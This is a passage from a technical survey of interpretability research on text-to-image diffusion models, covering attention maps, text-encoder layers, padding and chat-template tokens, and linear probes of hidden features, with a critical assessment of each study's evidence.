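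Liu and colleagues got better results by copying self-attention. Its queries, keys and values all come from image positions, so the attention matrix records how much each position draws on every other. On a 64 by 64 grid, the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. The team used singular value decomposition to extract the main patterns from these matrices, and for a picture of a white horse, the strongest pattern showed the horse's outline. Self-attention thus groups positions that belong together, without labels for what they depict.

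The same kind of classifier did much worse on self-attention maps. Its average accuracy was 55% for dogs, 44% for sheep, and between 0 and 19% for the five colours the paper lists, where guessing among ten colours would give 10%. When Liu and colleagues copied the self-attention maps in all 16 layers, the picture kept so much of its old structure that the edit failed. Copying them only in layers 4 to 14 kept most of the structure and let the new prompt change the object. Patashnik and colleagues, who wanted an object's shape to vary, also found that copying the whole self-attention map prevented this.

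Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 756 edits of generated pictures of cars. Copying self-attention scored 0.266 and Prompt-to-Prompt 0.245 on a measure that uses CLIP to check whether the picture changed as the prompt did. The difference supports their claim that copied cross-attention can block an edit. It is weaker evidence about layout, which the measure does not test directly.

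### Four kinds of attention in an MMDiT

*Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) splits an MMDiT's attention matrix, which covers image and text tokens together, into four parts. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium uses 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, so the whole matrix is 4,429 by 4,429.

| Part | Tokens that supply the queries | Tokens that supply the keys and values | Nearest equivalent in a U-Net |
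|---|---|---|---|
| Image-image | Image | Image | Self-attention |
| Image-text | Image | Text | Cross-attention |
| Text-image | Text | Image | None |
| Text-text | Text | Text | None during denoising |

The names vary between papers. Shin and colleagues call the second part "text-to-image" because information flows from the text to the image. Others call it "image-to-text" because the queries come from the image and are compared with keys from the text. Each name in the table starts with the source of the queries.

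In a U-Net, each image position's cross-attention weights over the text tokens sum to 1, even if none of the tokens is relevant. In an MMDiT, that sum covers both text tokens and image positions, so the share that goes to the text can differ from block to block.

Shin and colleagues found that the image-image part shows spatial layout, much as self-attention does in a U-Net, and that text tokens attend mostly to themselves. Both the image-text and text-image parts can locate a word, but the image-text part locates it better. In the text-image part, a word divides its attention among all image positions, so a large object gets little at each position.

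Their editing test, which resembles the one by Liu and colleagues, ran an old and a new prompt together on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 and copied the image tokens' queries and keys from the old run into the new one. Copying during the first 20% of the steps was enough to keep the structure. Copying only the image-image part of the attention gave almost the same pictures, which suggests that this part accounts for most of the effect.

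Larger models had noisier maps, and in every model the shallowest and deepest blocks were noisier than the rest. Summing the maps from every block, as DAAM does, would include many poor ones, so Shin and colleagues compared each block's maps with outlines from a separate segmentation model over 100 prompts and used only the five blocks that matched best.

### Seg4Diff

*Seg4Diff* (2025) examines Stable Diffusion 3 block by block to find where text enters the image. Its analysis uses 50 varied prompts from DrawBench, a standard test set, and begins with the attention weights. The image-text part of the attention matrix is about 40 times smaller than the image-image part, but text tokens received a much larger share of the attention from image positions than an even spread would give them. Text tokens attended mainly to other text tokens.

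Weights alone do not measure how much a token contributes, because the layer multiplies each weight by the token's value. In the two-position example, the left position gives "bear" a weight of 0.6 and "and" a weight of 0.1. If the value for "bear" had length 1 and the value for "and" had length 10, "bear" would contribute 0.6 and "and" would contribute 1.0. *Seg4Diff* therefore measured the average length of the values in every block. In block 9 of 24, counting from the shallow end, the text tokens' values were much longer than the image tokens'. The image features in that block also fell into groups that matched objects, whereas in most other blocks they mainly reflected position.

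To test whether block 9 matters for the picture, the team blurred its image-text attention weights and generated the picture again. The blur ran across the tokens, which mixed up the words each position drew on but kept its total attention to text the same. The new picture no longer matched the prompt. The same blur in other blocks mostly left the content intact and did minor damage to structure or quality. The team also pushed each of the original network's predictions away from the blurred network's, and reported visibly better pictures.

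They then used block 9 to segment photographs. They encoded a photograph, added noise, and ran the network once with a prompt listing the classes in the photograph, such as "car mountain sky water". They averaged the heads to get one map per class, then assigned each pixel to the class with the highest weight. The table gives the mIoU on five standard datasets. It also includes iSeg, which refines the cross-attention maps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with self-attention, and CorrCLIP, which builds on CLIP.

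| Method and model | Pascal VOC | Pascal Context | COCO-Object | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seg4Diff*, Stable Diffusion 3 | 89.2 | 49.0 | 62.0 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| *Seg4Diff*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 86.1 | 43.4 | 57.8 | 23.8 | 30.7 |
| *Seg4Diff*, FLUX.1-dev | 83.1 | 38.2 | 50.6 | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| iSeg, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 82.9 | 39.2 | 57.3 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| CorrCLIP | 91.8 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 28.8 |

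The comparison with CorrCLIP somewhat favors *Seg4Diff*, which receives only the classes present in the image, while CorrCLIP has to choose from the full list. The team also picked the noise level that worked best on Pascal VOC and COCO-Object, which are also test sets, so the scores there are probably a little high. Still, the method uses only raw attention weights from a single block at a single noise level. FLUX.1-dev, the largest of the three MMDiTs, scored lowest on every dataset, which fits the noisier maps that Shin and colleagues saw in larger models.

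Block 9 also stood out in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but in FLUX.1-dev the corresponding blocks were 12 and 17. It seems that MMDiTs generally have a few blocks with strong text values and good attention maps, though their positions can differ between models.

In block 9, different heads highlighted different parts of an object, such as a bear's ears and legs, and the average of their maps covered the whole bear. This shows only that the heads divide a region between them. It does not establish that they represent a whole and its parts.

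Padding tokens also behaved unexpectedly, with individual tokens attending to coherent objects and regions even when the prompt was empty. A token can evidently have a neat map without contributing any word's meaning. Using these maps as outlines gave an mIoU of 54.9 on Pascal VOC and 44.9 on ADE20K, compared with 62.0 and 42.4 for DiffCut, a method designed for segmentation without labels.

Finally, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 10,000 images, training block 9 to produce maps that matched hand-labelled or otherwise supplied masks. The CLIP score for MS-COCO captions rose from 26.06 to 26.23. The comparison model had no extra training, so some of this small gain may come from the additional images and captions rather than the better maps.

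### ConceptAttention

An attention layer first computes attention weights, then uses them to mix the values into outputs. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) used these outputs from FLUX.1-schnell.

The user chooses some one-word concepts, such as "cat" and "sky", which need not appear in the prompt. The T5 encoder turns each one into a token, and the network processes these concept tokens with the same weights as the prompt's text. Concept tokens can attend to the image and to one another, but the image and the prompt ignore them, so the picture stays exactly the same. In each block, the method compares the output $o_x$ at every image position with the output $o_c$ for every concept:

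$$\phi = \operatorname{softmax}(o_x o_c^{\top})$$

The softmax makes the concepts compete at each position, and the method averages the resulting maps over the last ten double-stream blocks.

Helbling and colleagues tested it on real photographs, encoded with a moderate amount of noise. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 pictures that mostly show one central object, and the Pascal VOC tests used 930 pictures with one class and 1,449 with several. DINO, a comparison method, is a vision model trained without labels, and its maps do not distinguish between classes. All the scores are mIoU.

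| Method and model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1-schnell | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Attention weights, FLUX.1-schnell | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| DINO self-attention | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

The advantage over attention weights may be partly due to the choice of baseline. Helbling and colleagues took those weights from the text-image part of the matrix, where words supply the queries. Shin and colleagues found that the image-text part gives better maps, as did *Seg4Diff*.

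Maps made by comparing the values before the layer mixed them scored only 29.7 on ImageNet-Segmentation, so the useful information comes from the mixing. Stopping the concept tokens from attending to each other lowered the score from 71.0 to 62.0. Helbling and colleagues suspect that this attention helps separate similar concepts.

Deeper double-stream blocks also gave better maps, though in FLUX.1 these blocks make up only the first third of the network. Adding a moderate amount of noise to the picture worked better than leaving it nearly clean. The pictures were photographs with noise added, so this result does not show at which step an object's position becomes fixed during generation.

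### Does a high weight mean influence?

Language researchers have argued for years over whether attention weights explain what a network does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights in text models often did not match other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and showed that such alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test.

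*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends avoiding the problem by using methods designed to measure the importance of each input. These methods require a lot of computation for image generators. Tang and colleagues considered them, but computing gradients would have required a backward pass for every pixel through all the denoising steps, and in their trials even slight changes to the input produced very different pictures.

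A word's attention map can overstate or understate the word's effect on the image. A word with a high weight may contribute little because its value vector is short. Even with a low weight, a word can matter because its meaning can reach the image through other tokens, as Yi and colleagues found for the end-of-sentence tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Good segmentation scores do not show that a word shaped the image, since a layer could match "bird" perfectly to a bird that earlier steps had already drawn. The ConceptAttention scores provide no evidence about a word's effect, because the concept tokens cannot affect the picture.

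Prompt-to-Prompt answers part of the objection. Copying the attention weights changed the picture in Imagen, so the weights as a whole do influence layout, and the "butterfly" and "fluffy" edits show that the weights for a single word also have an effect. The copied weights came from an ordinary run, so they were less likely than artificial ones to disrupt the network. But these edits do not show that a word acts mainly where its map is bright.

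Tang and colleagues came closer to testing that. They held all the cross-attention maps fixed and changed "rusty" to "wooden" in a prompt about a rusty shovel in a clean shed. Both the shovel and the shed became wooden. This result agrees with the map for "rusty", which had covered much of the picture, but the agreement is only suggestive because self-attention and convolutions can also spread a change from the shovel to the shed.

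The blur test in *Seg4Diff* is good evidence that the image-text weights in block 9 matter, and it isolates attention better than removing a whole block would. Its comparison between blocks is less reliable because the blur replaces each weight with nearly the plain average of five neighbouring tokens, which changes weights concentrated on one word much more than weights that are already even. Blurring block 9 may have had the largest effect partly because it changed the weights most. Changing weights in a network without retraining it can also bias a test, as *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) points out.

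A stricter test would reduce one word's weights only inside the bright part of its map, then reduce them by the same amount elsewhere in the picture. If only the first reduction made the object disappear, the map would mark where the word acts. Repeating the test for each block and step would show when it acts there.

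## How the prompt is encoded and carried into the image

The text encoder transforms each word of the prompt through a stack of layers (24 in Stable Diffusion 2.1) before any image position attends to it. The denoising network gets nearly all its information about the prompt from the encoder's output.

### Pictures from inside the text encoder

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, used the image generator itself to inspect the encoder's unfinished work. Their method has three steps:

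1. Run the prompt and its padding through the text encoder, and take the output of an intermediate layer.
2. Apply the normalization that usually follows the last layer, which rescales each token's numbers to the range the diffusion model expects.
3. Give the result to the unchanged diffusion model in place of the finished encoding, and generate a picture.

If $h^{\ell}$ is the output of layer $\ell$, the picture is

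$$I_\ell = \text{Diff}\big(\text{LN}_{\text{final}}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

The method needs no training, but it does need the normalization. Without that step the pictures were meaningless.

The team compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP encoder, with DeepFloyd, which uses T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. They generated images from every fourth layer, with four seeds per prompt. Ten annotators and the vision-language model GPT-4V then answered about 66,500 questions about the images, such as whether an object was present. The main results are for DeepFloyd and cover only prompts for which the complete model produced a correct image.

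Simple prompts produced correct images at shallower layers than complex ones. Single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between about 20 and 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, "a yellow dolphin" by layer 16, and "a pink snail and an orange donut" only at layer 24. Images from shallower layers often contained the right things in the wrong relation, and Toker and colleagues describe these layers as a "bag of concepts". For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud.

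The layer numbers alone are weaker evidence than these examples, because complex prompts would succeed at later layers even if the encoder handled every word at the same pace. A prompt with two objects and two colours has four things to get right, and if each were right 80% of the time, all four would be right only 41% of the time.

Rare animals also needed more layers. The team estimated how often an animal occurs in the training data from visits to Wikipedia pages. Common animals such as the kangaroo could appear by layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the deepest layers. DeepFloyd's pictures first showed an unspecified animal, then a mammal or a bird, and finally the species. Pictures of 30 celebrities similarly went from a human figure to a recognisable face.

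### CLIP and T5

With CLIP, the first meaningful picture of a rare animal usually looked much like the final one, and the deeper layers refined it without the same progression from general to specific.

The encoders also differed in which of two objects appeared first. Toker and colleagues used captions with two nouns, one of which depends grammatically on the other, as "kitchen" depends on "table" in "kitchen table". The main noun came first in 40 captions and second in another 40. In some cases, both objects appeared at the same layer.

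| Encoder | Position of the main noun | First noun appeared at a shallower layer | Second noun appeared at a shallower layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | First | 50.8% | 33.9% |
| T5 | Second | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP | First | 58.4% | 23.8% |
| CLIP | Second | 54.9% | 27.9% |

With T5, the main noun tended to appear first, while with CLIP it was the noun that came first in the caption. Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoders' different training objectives may be responsible. Reading direction is a simpler possible explanation, since CLIP's encoding of the first noun cannot use information from the second, whereas T5's encoding of each noun can use information from the other. Each group had only 40 captions, so the percentages are imprecise.

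### What these pictures can mislead about

The diffusion model was trained only on the output of the encoder's last layer. A poor picture generated from an intermediate layer's output may therefore mean that the layer lacks the information, or that it stores the information in a form the diffusion model cannot use.

The same problem affects the logit lens, which reads a language model's intermediate layers as though they were its last. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the method's predictions were biased by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, and that representations differ more when more layers separate them. *DecoderLens* (2023) applied the idea to models with a separate encoder and decoder, and got invented or empty outputs from the shallowest encoder layers.

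The final normalization removes part of the mismatch between intermediate and final values. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, found that it cut the distance between the two distributions from 0.20 to 0.05 over 100 prompts. But two layers can have values of similar size and still arrange information differently.

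Training a diffusion model on an intermediate layer is a fairer test of what the layer contains. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) did this with Mistral-7B, a language model, and got better results from layer 15 than from the last layer. *GRAN-TED* (2025) reports that averaging all the layers, after normalizing each one, works better than using any single layer. So useful information is present well before the last layer, at least in language models used as encoders.

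Researchers can also train a small translator for each layer, as in the tuned lens, but the translator may do some of the computation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such translators can hide intermediate steps by producing something close to the model's final answer.

A good picture can also mislead, because the diffusion model fills in whatever the text leaves out. If layer 12 encodes a dik-dik only weakly, the diffusion model may draw a generic mammal because mammals are common in its training pictures. The images could then progress from animal to mammal to species because the signal is growing stronger, even if the encoder never represents "mammal" as a category that contains the dik-dik.

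Of the simple prompts that DeepFloyd got wrong, such as those for one coloured object, about 80% had a correct picture at some shallower layer. The deeper layers may have damaged a good encoding. The correct pictures may also be luck, since several layers and four seeds gave each prompt many chances to come out right.

Won and colleagues provide better evidence that deeper encoder layers can lose information. They multiplied the output of the encoder's first layer by 0.2 and added it to the finished encoding during the early denoising steps. They tested this on 504 prompts that contradict how a famous subject looks, such as "Knitted Mona Lisa". A vision-language model scored how well each picture matched its prompt, and the average score rose from 0.625 to 0.707 on Stable Diffusion 3.0 and from 0.596 to 0.621 on version 2.1.

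Their theoretical argument adds little. It uses the data processing inequality, which states that a layer cannot contain more information about the prompt than the layer it was computed from. But both layers may contain the same amount, and the raw words contain at least as much as any layer, so the inequality does not explain why adding the first layer's output helps.

### Which tokens hold the meaning

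In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) asked how the finished encoding divides a prompt's meaning among its tokens. They encoded the whole prompt, kept the output for one token, replaced the others with outputs from a prompt made entirely of padding, and generated a picture. Their main results are for FLUX.1-schnell, whose text tokens come from T5.

One or two tokens usually held the meaning of a whole expression. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge. Removing the tokens that could not produce their object on their own reduced the share of failed prompts from 16.5% to 13%.

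An item's tokens rarely picked up the meaning of another item in the prompt. In 89% of 15,950 pairs, one item's tokens did not produce the other item. For example, the token "dog" in "a green dog" produced a dog with no sign of green. Since the model can draw green dogs, it must combine the two words later, in the denoising network. When tokens did pick up another item's meaning, the result was sometimes a mistake, as when the token "pool" in "a pool by a table" produced a pool table.

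Liu and colleagues found traces of the colour in the attention map for "car" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so CLIP may behave differently. The two methods also differ in sensitivity, since a classifier can detect a trace too weak to colour a picture.

### When padding tokens carry information

FLUX.1 pads prompts to 512 tokens, compared with 77 for Stable Diffusion. Most language models ignore padding, but image generators usually process it like any other text. *Padding Tone* (2025), by Toker and others, tested six models with 500 prompts and ten seeds each.

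In the first test, the team replaced the text encoder's outputs for either the word tokens or the padding tokens with outputs from an all-padding prompt. They then used KID, which is lower when two sets of pictures are more alike, to measure how much the resulting set differed from the normal one.

| Model | Text encoder during training | KID, word tokens kept | KID, padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
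| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

The padding held almost no meaning when the encoder was frozen during training, but an encoder trained along with the image model learned to put meaning there. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding alone reproduced the normal pictures better than the words did, and the padding nearest the words held the most meaning.

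Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably an exception to this pattern. Its encoder is also frozen, but it pads with copies of the end-of-sentence token, which Yi and colleagues found to carry much of the prompt.

Padding tokens that start out empty can still pick up information about the prompt inside an MMDiT, where text tokens change from block to block. For the second test, the team ran FLUX.1-schnell on the full prompt and on an all-padding prompt. Before every attention block, at every denoising step, they kept the full prompt's padding tokens and replaced its word tokens with tokens from the all-padding run. The CLIP similarity to the normal image was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the all-padding prompt and 0.91 when they kept only the word tokens.

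The padding seemed to hold appearance more than content. When the prompt described a cosy living room with a napping raccoon, padding alone gave a cosy style but matched the rest of the prompt poorly. The team compares such tokens to "registers", spare tokens that a network uses to store intermediate results. FLUX.1 also receives a CLIP summary of the prompt separately, so some of the similarity could come from that summary unless the test replaced it too.

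### Template tokens in Qwen-Image and FLUX.2

Many newer generators use a large language model as their text encoder and wrap the prompt in a chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's message. Qwen-Image discards the template text before the prompt and keeps five tokens after it: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that these tokens store the object's identity while the network draws it.

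They first split the attention from image positions to text into two parts, attention to prompt tokens and attention to template tokens. The table gives averages over 553 short prompts from GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects.

| Model | Template tokens kept | Share of attention to text that goes to the template | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
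|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 5 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5 | 78% | 6.9 times |
| FLUX.2 | 33 | 92% | 3.3 times |
| Krea-2-Turbo | 5 | 67% | 3.1 times |

For prompts averaging 82 tokens, the template's share in Qwen-Image fell to 29%, but each template token still received 7.2 times as much attention as a prompt token. The pattern also held in the editing model Qwen-Image-Edit-2511.

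High attention to a token is weak evidence that the token is important. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, blocked the most-attended token for each attention head in Stable Diffusion 3, in one layer or in three. This hardly changed how well the pictures matched their prompts, but it changed the pictures themselves about six times as much as blocking the same number of random tokens did. Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, so its most-attended tokens may serve a different function from those in models that have one.

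Li and colleagues therefore intervened, first on the encoder's output. When they combined the words from one prompt with the template tokens from another, the picture matched the prompt that supplied the words. They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and substituted the average into 40 others. The median similarity to the original pictures was 0.99. A few pictures changed completely, often into a generic portrait, which is also what the model draws from an empty prompt. Stronger guidance mostly restored the right object. The template tokens therefore carry very little of the prompt's meaning when they enter the denoising network.

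The next experiments used a version of Qwen-Image-2512 distilled to two steps, run for a single step. The network has 60 blocks and 1,440 attention heads. The team ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" side by side and copied the queries, keys and values of heads from the banana run into the apple run. Copying did not produce a banana when the team started with the heads that attended most to the prompt, but about 18% of the heads were enough when it started with those that attended least.

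Most of the 270 heads the team located were at the two ends of the network, with 89 in the first ten blocks and 85 in the last ten. Copying only the shallow group cleanly turned the apple into a banana. Copying only the middle group changed almost nothing, and copying only the deep group left distortions.

To find out where the template tokens get their content, Li and colleagues stopped them from attending to either the prompt or the image tokens, starting in the first block and adding one block at a time. The apple remained when the template tokens could not attend to the prompt. Cutting off the image tokens had little effect in the first block alone, but the apple was lost once the second block was included. The team concludes that meaning passes from the prompt to the image tokens in block 1 and from the image tokens to the template tokens in block 2, and that deeper blocks then read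 it from the template tokens.

The evidence supports parts of this route better than the whole. The masking shows that the template tokens depend on the image tokens and hardly at all on the prompt. It doesn't show that they get "apple" from the image tokens, because cutting them off may leave them in a state that disrupts later blocks. The team also didn't stop the image tokens from reading the prompt after block 1, which would directly test whether one block is enough. The reading back also seems to build up slowly, since the attention each template token receives reaches half its later level only at block 11.

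The head transplant is also harder to interpret because it copied the image tokens' queries, keys and values along with the text's. In an appendix, Li and colleagues copied only the template tokens' queries, keys and values. The apple soon disappeared, but no banana replaced it, and the picture drifted towards the model's default. They accept that part of the object's identity must lie in the prompt tokens and especially in the image tokens. The template tokens appear to be necessary for keeping the object, but they may not store it.

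FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo gave similar results in the head transplant, but the masking results come from the distilled Qwen model. A single step from pure noise also cannot show how the route changes once the latent contains a picture.

The team's last experiment did use the full model, removing 288 heads from Qwen-Image-2512 during the last 80% of the denoising steps. GenEval accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.5% when they removed the heads that attended most to the prompt, and to 69.6% when they removed those that attended most to the template. Li and colleagues take the difference as support for their account. But removing 288 heads at random cut accuracy to 51.3%, so the heads that attend most to the template matter less than a typical head does. The early steps had also done much to determine the objects before the removal began, so the small loss from removing the heads that attended most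 to the prompt does not show that the model could have worked without them from the start.

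## Reading layout, depth and object identity from hidden features

Every block of a denoising network outputs a list of numbers for each position on its image grid. Researchers were analyzing these lists before Stable Diffusion existed. If the lists for all the positions on a dog are similar to each other and different from the lists for the grass, the block has in some sense separated the dog from the grass.

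### One pass through the network

Most studies add noise to a photograph, run the network on it once, often with an empty prompt, and copy the output of one block. This output is a grid with one vector $f_p$ for each position $p$. Interpolation can enlarge the grid if every pixel needs its own vector.

The quickest way to look at the result is principal component analysis, which needs no labels. With $\bar f$ as the average vector, it finds the direction along which the vectors differ most:

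$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_p \big(u \cdot (f_p - \bar f)\big)^2$$

It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Using each position's coordinates along the first three directions as red, green and blue values gives a map in which positions with similar features have similar colours. But the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones the network uses.

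A second method matches positions between two pictures. For a point $p_1$ in the first picture, such as a cat's left ear, it finds the position in the second picture whose vector points in the most similar direction:

$$p_2 = \arg\min_{p} \left(1 - \frac{f^{(1)}_{p_1} \cdot f^{(2)}_{p}}{\|f^{(1)}_{p_1}\|\,\|f^{(2)}_{p}\|}\right)$$

The quantity in brackets is the cosine distance, which ignores the lengths of the vectors.

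A linear probe does use labels. It predicts a class for each position, or a single number such as depth:

$$\hat y_p = \operatorname{softmax}(W f_p + b), \qquad \hat d_p = w \cdot f_p + b$$

Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the features at one position at a time, so it can do little recognition of its own. Several of the best-known studies use larger probes, which can do more.

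### Segmentation and matching

Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, studied U-Nets that generate horses or faces directly in pixels, without a text prompt. They trained a small multi-layer classifier to name the part at each pixel from the network's hidden features, with 21 classes for horses and 34 for faces. They trained it on 20 hand-labelled pictures and tested it on 20 others, and repeated this for all 18 blocks in the enlarging half of the network and for a range of noise levels.

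Blocks in the middle of that half gave the best results, and low noise levels worked much better than high ones. Large parts stayed readable under more noise than small parts did. Blocks near the bottleneck were better for large parts and blocks near the output for small ones. (The paper calls the blocks near the bottleneck "deep" and those near the output "shallow", because it measures depth from the outside of the U.)

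Noise hides small parts of a photograph before large ones, so any network would show large objects first and small ones later. This result therefore doesn't establish that a model generates them in that order. During generation, if the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole picture, so activations at an early step may reveal the coming layout even at a noise level that would wipe out a photograph.

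In their final method, Baranchuk and colleagues combined features from five blocks at three low noise levels, giving 8,448 numbers per pixel. Trained on 40 labelled bedroom pictures, it reached a mean intersection over union of 49.4, compared with 45.0 for MAE, a vision model that had learned from the same unlabelled pictures by filling in missing patches. For cats and faces, its lead over MAE was smaller than the reported spread between runs. A recent successor, *Diffuse2Seg* (2026), first learns to segment without labels. After fine-tuning on 100 labelled pictures, it reached 93.5% of the average recall of a reference model that had used 100,000, though another unsupervised method reached 90.7% under the same conditions.

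In *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* (2023), Tang, Jia and colleagues matched positions by the cosine distance between their activations, without a classifier. Their method, DIFT, averages the activations over several random draws of noise to make them steadier. They tested it on SPair-71k, a set of picture pairs in which people have marked matching points, such as the same wheel on two different bicycles. A match counts as correct if its distance from the marked point is within 10% of the longer side of the object's bounding box.

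| Model | Training pictures | Points matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION | 59.5% |
| OpenCLIP | LAION | 41.4% |
| Ablated Diffusion Model | ImageNet | 52.0% |
| DINO | ImageNet | 36.7% |

Each diffusion model beat a vision model trained on basically the same pictures, so the pictures alone do not explain the result. Learning to generate seems to give corresponding parts similar activations, although the models' different architectures may also contribute. When scored picture by picture, Stable Diffusion got 52.9% of the points right, close to the 55.3% of the best method trained on marked pairs. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% for birds to 31.2% for boats.

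Tang, Jia and colleagues chose the noise level and layer that scored best on SPair-71k, which inflates their scores a little, but they did the same for the other models. More noise and a shallower layer tended to capture meaning better, while less noise and a deeper layer captured fine detail better. The best choice therefore depends on the task. A claim in this literature such as "layer 10 is the most informative" usually means only that layer 10 was best at one particular task.

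### Depth and foreground during generation

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 15 denoising steps for each, and recorded the outputs of all 16 self-attention layers at every step. They labelled the finished pictures with two existing vision models, one that estimates how far away each pixel is and one that outlines the most prominent object. After removing unsuitable pictures, such as distorted ones and flat comic art, they had 617 left and used 246 for training and 371 for testing.

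They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and step. They scored the outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. They scored depth with the root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Step | Outline (Dice) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
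| Denoising network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder that converts latents to pixels | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder that converts latents to pixels | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The last row uses a random network as a control. Each vector has up to 1,280 numbers, and a probe with that many inputs can find accidental patterns, so the control shows how well a probe can do from chance and the input alone. The probe did poorly on the random network, so training had evidently produced activations from which depth and foreground are easy to read, even though the network was never given depth information.

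The probes picked out the main object at step 2 and the layout of a hotel room by step 5, when the decoded latent still looked like noise. The outlining model detected nothing in those noisy pictures, and the depth model failed until step 11.

That comparison probably exaggerates the activations' advantage. Chen and colleagues decoded the noisy latent. The predicted clean image at step 5 of 15 would likely have shown a blurry version of the main shapes, so running the two vision models on that image would be a fairer comparison. The probes may still do better, but by a smaller margin.

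### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

A probe can read information that the network never uses. This is most likely late in denoising, when the latent is nearly a finished picture and a probe can recover a reasonable outline even from the autoencoder.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the network uses depth and foreground by turning the probe around. They took the outline of the main object and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. Then they adjusted the activation $h$ until the frozen probe $P$ reported the object in its new place $d'$:

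$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, \frac{\partial\, \mathcal{L}(P(h), d')}{\partial h}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the probe's output and the shifted outline, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. With the same prompt and starting noise, they made these adjustments in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's enlarging half during the first five steps, then let the run finish normally.

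The object usually moved. Over 1,855 runs, the object's outline in the new picture matched the shifted outline with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for its outline in the original picture. A similar experiment on depth, which changed activations in all the self-attention layers during the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Changing the activations only in later steps did not move the object effectively, which fits the prompt-switching results.

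This is much better evidence than a probe score, because arbitrary damage to the activations might change the picture but would be unlikely to put the motorbike where the experimenters had chosen. It is less certain what the direction represents. The probe learned it from outlines of prominent objects, but it might represent something closer to "the subject of the prompt goes here", and changing that would also move the object. The evidence for depth includes a few handmade examples that are harder to explain in other ways. Inserting a copy of an object's depth map elsewhere in the scene produced a second object there, and increasing the distance in the map made that object look farther away.

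### Comparing layers, steps and architectures

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) ran the same kind of test on several models. They added noise to photographs, ran each network with an empty prompt, and trained a classifier with four convolutional layers to name the breed of a cat or dog. The models included DeepFloyd-IF, which generates in pixels, and DiT, an early diffusion transformer that takes a class label instead of a prompt. They numbered the noise levels from 0 for a clean picture to 1,000 for pure noise.

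| Model | Where the activations came from | Accuracy, level 25 | Accuracy, level 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Second enlarging stage | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Bottleneck | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Second enlarging stage | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Bottleneck | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Second enlarging stage | 84.1% | 76.1% |
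| DiT | Block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT | Block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

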